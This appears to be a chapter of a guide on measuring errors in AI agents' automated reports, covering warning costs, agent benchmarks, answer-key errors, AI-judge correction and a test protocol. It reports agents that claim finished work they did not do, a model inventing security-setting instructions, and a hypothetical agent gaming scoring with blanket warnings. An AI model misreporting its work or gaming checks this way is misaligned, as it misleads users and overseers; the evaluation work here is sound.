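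The line for checks that did not run exists because a missing result can look like a good one. In Wu's system, a summary counted only failed checks, so it left out the ones that crashed and reported that everything was in order. Another 67 checks "passed" for months without running anything because the software looked for their code in the wrong place.

The word in capitals is one of four statuses:

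| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All expected records arrived and no check failed | The script read all 60 invoices |
| Partial | A known part is missing | Three invoices would not open |
| Doubtful | The records arrived, but a check failed | All 240 prices are identical to last month's, although the supplier announced an increase |
| Nothing done | The run produced no new result | The supplier's website returned only a login form |

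Ordinary code should set the status from the counts and checks, not from the model's description of the run. That code also has to be correct. One job in Wu's system was supposed to use an AI model to write a weekly review. When the call to the model failed, a backup routine filled the review with leftover headings, and the status file still recorded that the model had worked. The result looked plausible enough that the error went unnoticed for weeks.

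Even when a report is correctly marked "complete", that label covers only the data and the checks. The script can still divide by cost instead of sales, so the agent should also state its assumptions in the report. Asking the user a clarifying question when the agent writes the script would settle the most important assumptions in advance.

A similar report helps with ongoing tasks that usually find nothing. An agent that watches for apartments could send a weekly message such as "Searched five websites every day for apartments under $1,200 and found none." If the budget should have been $2,100, the user would see the mistake.

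### What warnings cost

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a check flags 90 percent of the wrong reports but also 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong reports | 27 | 3 |
| 970 correct reports | about 49 | about 921 |

As with the AI reviewer described earlier, most warnings are false. Only 27 of about 76, or 36 percent, are justified. The check is still useful because the error rate among reports without a warning falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent.

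Whether the false warnings are tolerable depends on how long each takes to resolve. Repeating the four-hour manual check after every warning would take about 300 hours per 1,000 reports, or 11 hours for each error found. If each warning instead lists the three invoices to look at and takes ten minutes to resolve, the total is less than half an hour per error found. A weekly report would get about four warnings a year.

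Adding checks also adds false warnings. If ten checks each misfire independently on 5 percent of correct reports, about 40 percent of correct reports will trigger at least one warning (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Warnings become less credible as agents improve. If only three of 1,000 reports are wrong, the same check produces about three justified warnings and 50 false ones, so only one in twenty is justified. An owner who switches to a better agent should therefore also raise the threshold for a warning. In the original example, cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would leave about ten false warnings, and 74 percent of all warnings would be justified.

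### When to stop, warn or only log

The trade-off for clarifying questions also applies to stopping a run before it emails customers a new price list. Suppose acting on a wrong report costs an average of $200. After a warning from the check above, the report has a 36 percent chance of being wrong, so going ahead would cost about $72 on average. If a delay costs $10, waiting is better. The script can still send the owner the report and hold back only the price list.

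If the owner reads the report before acting on it, a warning beside the number is usually enough, and the owner still gets correct reports that the check flagged by mistake. But when a run has no meaningful result, for example because the sales service returned nothing, a margin with a warning is worse than no margin, because someone may copy the number into another document without the warning.

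A log is suitable for events that didn't affect the result, such as a page that loaded on the second attempt, but a poor place for anything the owner needs to know. One program in Wu's system couldn't find a configuration file and switched to a mode without its usual filter. It recorded the change in its log, but nobody read it for five days.

An alert may arrive and still be useless. For two days, Wu's assistant failed to produce its evening digest because a backup AI service's free quota had run out, but the only alert it sent was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The service had included the cause in its response, but each program that passed the error along dropped some of the details. A useful alert would have named the quota and given its reset time.

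Alerts also need a route that doesn't depend on whatever has failed. During one outage of the assistant's message system, a night-time filter blocked both alert channels, a monitoring program only wrote to its log, and a restart program reported success without checking. If the shop's email account stops working, an emailed warning won't arrive. A separate service could send a text message if no report has arrived by nine on Monday.

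The software stored the assistant's alerts in the same conversation as the owner's messages, which caused a problem. Thirty-six minutes after one alert, the owner asked about something else, and the model responded with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Wu's system now removes alerts from the conversation before sending it to the model.

There is little direct evidence on how ordinary users respond to warnings about automated reports. The engineers at Meta who silenced a noisy data alert had a professional reason to care about it, so a shop owner is unlikely to be more patient. More encouragingly, in tests of Spreadsheet Guardian, people whose spreadsheets had specific test rules judged their work more realistically than people with only general checks. Both results suggest that a few specific warnings are better than many vague ones. The owner could also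 record whether each warning was justified, and after a year adjust or remove any check that was wrong nearly every time.

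## Measuring correctness in tests and in use

An owner who records whether each warning was justified learns how many warnings are false, but not how many reports without a warning are wrong. Finding that out requires knowing the right result for at least some reports. Researchers running a test know it from the start, but in daily use somebody has to work it out.

### What a test can score

Tests of agents differ in what they compare with the known outcome. *Agent-Diff* (2026) presents one such test and lists others that score the agent's tool calls, its response or the state it leaves a system in. The table shows three options for the shop.

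| What the test compares | An error it can find | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | The email gives a margin of 28 percent instead of 30 | The script ignores refunds, but there were none that week |
| The final state of files and records | The agent also changed prices in the sales sheet | The agent updated the right record but described the change wrongly |
| The computation | The script ignores refunds, even if there were none that week | The script is right, but the supplier's prices are out of date |

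### Scoring the state an agent leaves behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a failure that looks like a success. A traveller asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent says it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, so a test that checks only the agent's message would pass the run.

ThinkingBox instead uses a program to compare the database at the end of each agent run with the expected one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Every run starts from the same invented records. The agent follows a written policy and talks to a simulated user, who supplies missing details only when asked. A missing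 change, a wrong value or an extra change fails the run, but the agent may use its tools in any order.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) also requires correct data in each system. Its tasks draw on workflows from Zapier, a service that connects apps, so they are closer to the automations that ordinary users set up.

To find out what a less thorough test would miss, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models:

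| How the failed run looked | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| It ended with a finished message and no open question | 84.9% |
| It also included a call to a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Two-thirds of the failures therefore looked complete in all three respects. The same models passed 41,827 runs, about a third of the total. Even if all the passing runs looked complete too, 56 percent of the complete-looking runs were failures. That percentage would be lower for the best models alone.

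In 43 percent of the failed runs, the database contained a change that shouldn't have been there, such as a duplicate record. A user who checks only whether the agent did what they asked wouldn't notice it.

On average across the models, 80 percent of failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. This is consistent with the table because the error can occur in the middle of a run. An agent might fail to refund an order and then successfully close the support ticket, so the last response contains no error.

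### Why one successful run is weak evidence

Repeating each task shows whether a model's failures are lasting or intermittent.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 of 507 | 106 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 of 507 | 45 of 507 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 of 507 | 147 of 507 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 of 507 | 31 of 507 |

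GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 passed almost the same share of runs, but Astra was more consistent. On most tasks it either succeeded every time or failed every time, so an owner could learn most of what they need to know from a single trial. Kimi succeeded at least once on 94 percent of the tasks but every time on only 13 percent. An owner who tried it once, got a good result and scheduled the job could easily get a wrong result the following week. Part of the variation comes from the simulated user, whose wording also changed between runs.

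The scores may understate what the newer models can do. Li and colleagues ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort and limited each response to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), which may help explain why Astra scored below the older GPT-5.4.

ThinkingBox also leaves out some kinds of silent error. For 477 of the tasks, it checks only the records, so an agent that makes the right change and then misdescribes it still passes. Each task has one correct end state, which excludes requests with several reasonable interpretations, such as the owner's undefined "margin".

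### Correct answers from invalid computations

A query can also return the right answer using the wrong method. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* sets out seven conditions for a trace, its term for the record of a computation.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace states the measure, filters, period, grouping and joins |
| Executable | It contains a query, program or plan that software can run or check |
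| Schema-valid | Every table and column it uses exists |
| Operator-faithful | Its operations match the request, for example an average and not a sum |
| Replayable | Running it again on the same data gives the same result |
| Answer-consistent | The agent's final message agrees with that result |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation and its assumptions |

The paper then measures how many correct answers lack this support:

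CAIT rate = correct answers with an invalid trace / all correct answers.

CAIT stands for "correct answer, invalid trace". The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the BIRD database test. They tried three prompts. One asked for a query straight away, and the other two asked for either a short summary of the steps or a structured plan before the query.

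| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct with an invalid trace | CAIT rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Plan first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

These counts are too small to show which prompt is best. If two of the 13 invalid traces in the second row had been valid, the row's invalid rate would have dropped from 59 to 50 percent. The experiment shows that an answer can match while the recorded query fails the check, but a failed check doesn't always mean a wrong query.

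The experiment's check covered only some of the seven conditions. It compared each query's joins, filters, grouping and other operations with those of a reference query, but queries with different operations can be equivalent. Suppose the reference query for weekly revenue joins the sales to the product list, although the sales sheet already contains every amount. If each product sold appears exactly once in the list, a query without the join always gives the same total, but a check for missing joins would still flag it. The researchers acknowledge that their check can reject valid rewrites, so the CAIT rate includes both wrong queries and queries whose correctness the check couldn't establish.

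More often, a query passed the check but did not give the reference answer. Across the three prompts, this happened with 91 of the 122 queries that passed. In each case, either the check missed a mistake, or the reference answer was itself wrong or too narrow.

Changing the data can show whether a query matched the expected answer by luck. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes a question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted the lap times as text, which puts "11:00.365" below any time that starts with a 2. The original data didn't expose the mistake, so the researchers added a lap of just over 11 minutes. A query that sorted the times as text then gave the wrong answer.

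An owner's agent could likewise run two versions of a script on several altered copies of the sales sheet. Matching results on every copy are good evidence, but not proof, that the versions are equivalent.

### Errors in answer keys

The lap-time mistake was in the answer key. The same audit, from January 2026, found problems in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8 percent) and in 76 of the 121 questions with published answers (62.8 percent) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder test.

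An AI agent tested each reference query against its database and reported possible errors. Two researchers then independently reviewed every report, and all four discussed the disagreements. They also looked for similar errors in other questions on the same data.

Some of the errors are the same ones that agents make:

- A question asks about grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses enrolment for "K-12", which includes kindergarten.
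- A date filter ends at the first moment of the last day, so it leaves out nearly all of that day's records.
- A join repeats rows, and the query counts them without removing the duplicates.

The audit defines errors broadly, including questions with more than one reasonable reading, which made up about 30 percent of the faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. This helps explain why its error rate is so much higher than the 6.9 percent of BIRD questions in which Liu and colleagues confirmed mistakes. A flawed question also doesn't always change which systems get credit for it.

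To measure the effect on scores, the researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them, including 41 reference queries, and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. One system also lost credit for two wrong answers that had matched the original key because the system and the person who wrote the key had left out the same step.

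The *Trace Integrity* experiment took its questions from BIRD Mini-Dev and used the reference queries to judge both the answers and the traces. If those queries contained many of these errors, some answers marked correct were wrong and some traces marked invalid were right.

An owner who tests a new script against old reports may be misled by mistakes in those reports. It is safer for two people to each calculate the figures for a few past weeks and settle any differences before seeing the script's result.

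### Planted faults

Testers plant faults to measure how well a check works, rather than how well an agent performs. The tester starts with a script and data known to be correct, changes one thing, such as a price or a filter, and sees whether the check raises a warning. The share of planted faults that the check catches is its recall. Running the check on unchanged copies gives its false alarm rate. The method is popular because the tester knows where every fault is, while nobody knows how many errors a real script contains.

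A planted fault should change the result. If the tester removes the refund filter in a week without refunds, the margin stays the same, so a check on the margin that raises no alert hasn't missed an error. The tester therefore needs to compare the output before and after planting each fault.

Recall may be high only because of which faults were planted, as in the datasheet study and the FlowCheck comparison, where the faults matched the rules being tested.

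Even without such a match, recall depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of misread numbers but only 10 percent of wrong definitions:

| Mix of errors | Recall |
|---|---|
| Planted: 80% misread numbers, 20% wrong definitions | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Real: 30% misread numbers, 70% wrong definitions | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34% |

Testers can easily plant misread numbers, since a program can change digits automatically. Wrong definitions take more thought to create, so testers are likely to plant too few of them.

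AI judges seem to find some types of error much more easily than others. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated judge with people who read full conversations between simulated customers and a coffee brand's ordering agent. The judge was better at detecting problems within a single message, such as an invented statistic, than problems that showed only across several messages, such as an item in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered. The ratings for each type are rough, but a test with faults planted only in single messages would probably overstate how well this judge detects errors.

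In one batch of 100 conversations, the system's automatic pass-or-fail decision flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The main cause was that the decision depended only on crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules, so the judge's scores had no effect on it. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but all 220 passed.

A planted-fault test should therefore follow each fault through to the owner's inbox. For the shop, a tester could damage one invoice and see whether Monday's email mentions it. Replaying errors that people found in earlier reports also helps because those errors really happened, but it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

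### Checking a sample of results in use

An automation in use has no answer key, but a person can work out the right result for a random sample. The shop's script reads 60 invoices a week, or 3,120 a year. Suppose the owner picks 60 of the year's invoices at random, compares the script's amounts with the PDFs and finds no errors.

If the script misreads a share p of all invoices, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5 percent, that is 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, or about one time in 22. After a clean sample, the owner can be fairly confident that the error rate isn't much above 5 percent, but 5 percent would still mean 156 misread invoices a year.

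In general, the highest error rate that a clean sample of n results leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

| Results checked without finding an error | Error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 9.5% |
| 60 | up to 4.9% |
| 300 | up to 1.0% |

If one of the 60 invoices turns out to be wrong, the limit rises from 4.9 to 7.7 percent.

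This reasoning requires a random sample. An owner who checks only the first 60 invoices in January will miss any errors caused by a supplier changing its layout in June. To find skipped invoices, the owner should start some of the checks from the invoice folder and look for the matching row.

The person checking should read the PDF before looking at the script's value, because a plausible number is easy to agree with. Having a second person repeat some of the checks also helps. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

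Finding no errors in a sample of invoices is evidence only that the amounts are correct. To check the definition of margin, the owner has to work through at least one complete report.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An AI judge can review every result instead of a sample, but the share it flags isn't the share that is wrong. The judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong results that it flags, which is the same as recall. Its specificity is the share of correct results that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from both groups:

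share flagged = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate).

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12 percent of the results. Then

error rate = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65 = 10.8 percent.

Of 1,000 results, about 108 are wrong. The judge flags about 75 of them, along with 45 correct ones. The estimated error rate of 10.8 percent is close to the 12 percent flagged only because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out. If the judge flagged 30 percent, the estimated error rate would be 38 percent, and if it flagged 6 percent, the estimate would be 1.5 percent.

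Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

The interval matters because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, based on results that people have already checked. In the example, the error rate would be 6.5 percent if the specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.95, and 14.7 percent if it were 0.98. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to include this uncertainty. Its judge, which decided whether pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar, correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly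 varying these counts and the selection of papers each time, and reported the range that contained the middle 95 percent of the estimates.

The correction works poorly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.15 and a specificity of 0.95, the denominator is only 0.10, so each additional percentage point of flagged results raises the estimate by ten points.

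If the judge flags nothing, the formula can't produce an error rate above zero, however many errors there are. For example, the judge flagged none of the ordering agent's 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without separate human review, a check that flags nothing gives no information about the true error rate.

Estimating sensitivity also takes a lot of checking, because it requires results already known to be wrong. If 5 percent of results are wrong, a person has to check about 1,000 to find 50 wrong ones. Planting faults takes less work but can bias the estimate. If the judge catches 70 percent of planted faults but only 40 percent of real errors, the true error rate in the example is 20 percent (0.07 / 0.35) instead of 10.8 percent.

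The same problem arises when the owner switches to a new agent. Reusing the judge's old sensitivity and specificity assumes that it is just as accurate on the new agent's results, but the new agent's errors may be subtler. The owner can test this assumption only by having people check a fresh sample of the new agent's results.

### Choosing which results to check

A random sample contains few unusual cases. If 2 percent of invoices are corrected versions of earlier ones, a sample of 60 has a 30 percent chance of including none of them (0.98⁶⁰ = 0.30). Yet these are the invoices a script is likely to get wrong. The owner should therefore check a larger share of unusual and costly results, such as corrected invoices, very large amounts, the first run after a website changes and anything with a warning.

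The combined sample then overstates the error rate, so the owner has to weight the results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 results are unusual.

| Group | Results | Checked | Wrong | Results each check represents | Estimated wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 60 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Unusual | 100 | 40 | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 11 | | 65 |

Eleven of the 100 checked results were wrong, but the estimated error rate is 6.5 percent because each ordinary result in the sample represents 15 results, while each unusual one represents only 2.5.

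The cost of errors can justify the extra checks on unusual results, even though most of the errors are in the ordinary group. If an ordinary error costs $20 and an unusual one $500, the 45 ordinary errors cost $900 and the 20 unusual ones cost $10,000. The owner still needs to check some ordinary results, because an error there could otherwise go unnoticed indefinitely.

Li and colleagues, for example, audited their simulated user, which was supposed to state only facts that the task supplied. Two AI judges reviewed 19,390 of its messages, flagged 1,227 as unsupported, accepted 18,106 and disagreed about the other 57. Two people then checked 60 flagged and 60 accepted messages without seeing the judges' labels. They confirmed only about half of the flags and found no problems in the accepted messages.

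About a quarter of the 120 sampled messages were unsupported. After weighting, the estimate for all messages is about 3 percent, roughly half the 6.3 percent that the judges flagged. None of the 60 accepted messages in the sample had a problem, but an error rate of about 5 percent among accepted messages is still plausible. That would mean the judges missed some 900 unsupported messages, and the overall rate could be as high as 8 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the accepted messages, so further checks would be most useful there.

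### A protocol for testing an agent

The following steps suit a test of an agent or script before somebody relies on it.

1. Write down the intended result for each task before running it, including definitions, the acceptable margin of error and any acceptable alternatives. Have a second person work out the answers independently.
2. Use ordinary tasks from past weeks as well as unusual ones. Test planted faults separately, and report their results separately too.
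3. Restore the same starting files and records before every run, and run each task several times.
4. Compare the final figure, the files and the records with what they should be, and look for changes that nobody requested. For a sample of the correct results, also read the computation or rerun it on altered data.
5. Assign each run to exactly one of five outcomes.
6. Report all five counts, the number of tasks and a range for each rate. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 40 tasks with five runs each provide less evidence than 200 different tasks.
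7. Once the automation is in use, check a weighted sample of its results, and repeat the test whenever the model, the script or a source changes.

The five outcomes depend on whether a result arrived, whether it was correct and whether it came with a warning.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Result without a warning | Correct result | Silent error |
| Result with a warning | False alarm | Warned error |
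| No usable result when one was due | Non-delivery | Non-delivery |

A warning should count only if it points to a specific problem. Otherwise an agent could keep its errors from being counted as silent by adding "this report may contain mistakes" to every email. If the tester counted such sentences as warnings, every correct report would count as a false alarm, so the trick would still show up in the results.

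Testers also need a rule for counting technical faults. Li and colleagues counted them as failed runs, while Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for another version of the test, describes reporting them separately. If a server breaks on Monday, the shop owner still gets no report, so the tester should count it as a non-delivery and note the cause.

Suppose two agents each complete 200 runs:

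| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 150 | 160 |
| Silent errors | 16 | 30 |
| Warned errors | 14 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Non-deliveries | 12 | 6 |

A test that scored only the final figure would favour B, which got 162 right, counting false alarms, compared with 158 for A. B also delivered a result more often. But 16 of A's 166 results without a warning were wrong, compared with 30 of B's 190. An owner who trusts every report that arrives without a warning would accept a wrong result about one time in ten with A and one time in six with B.
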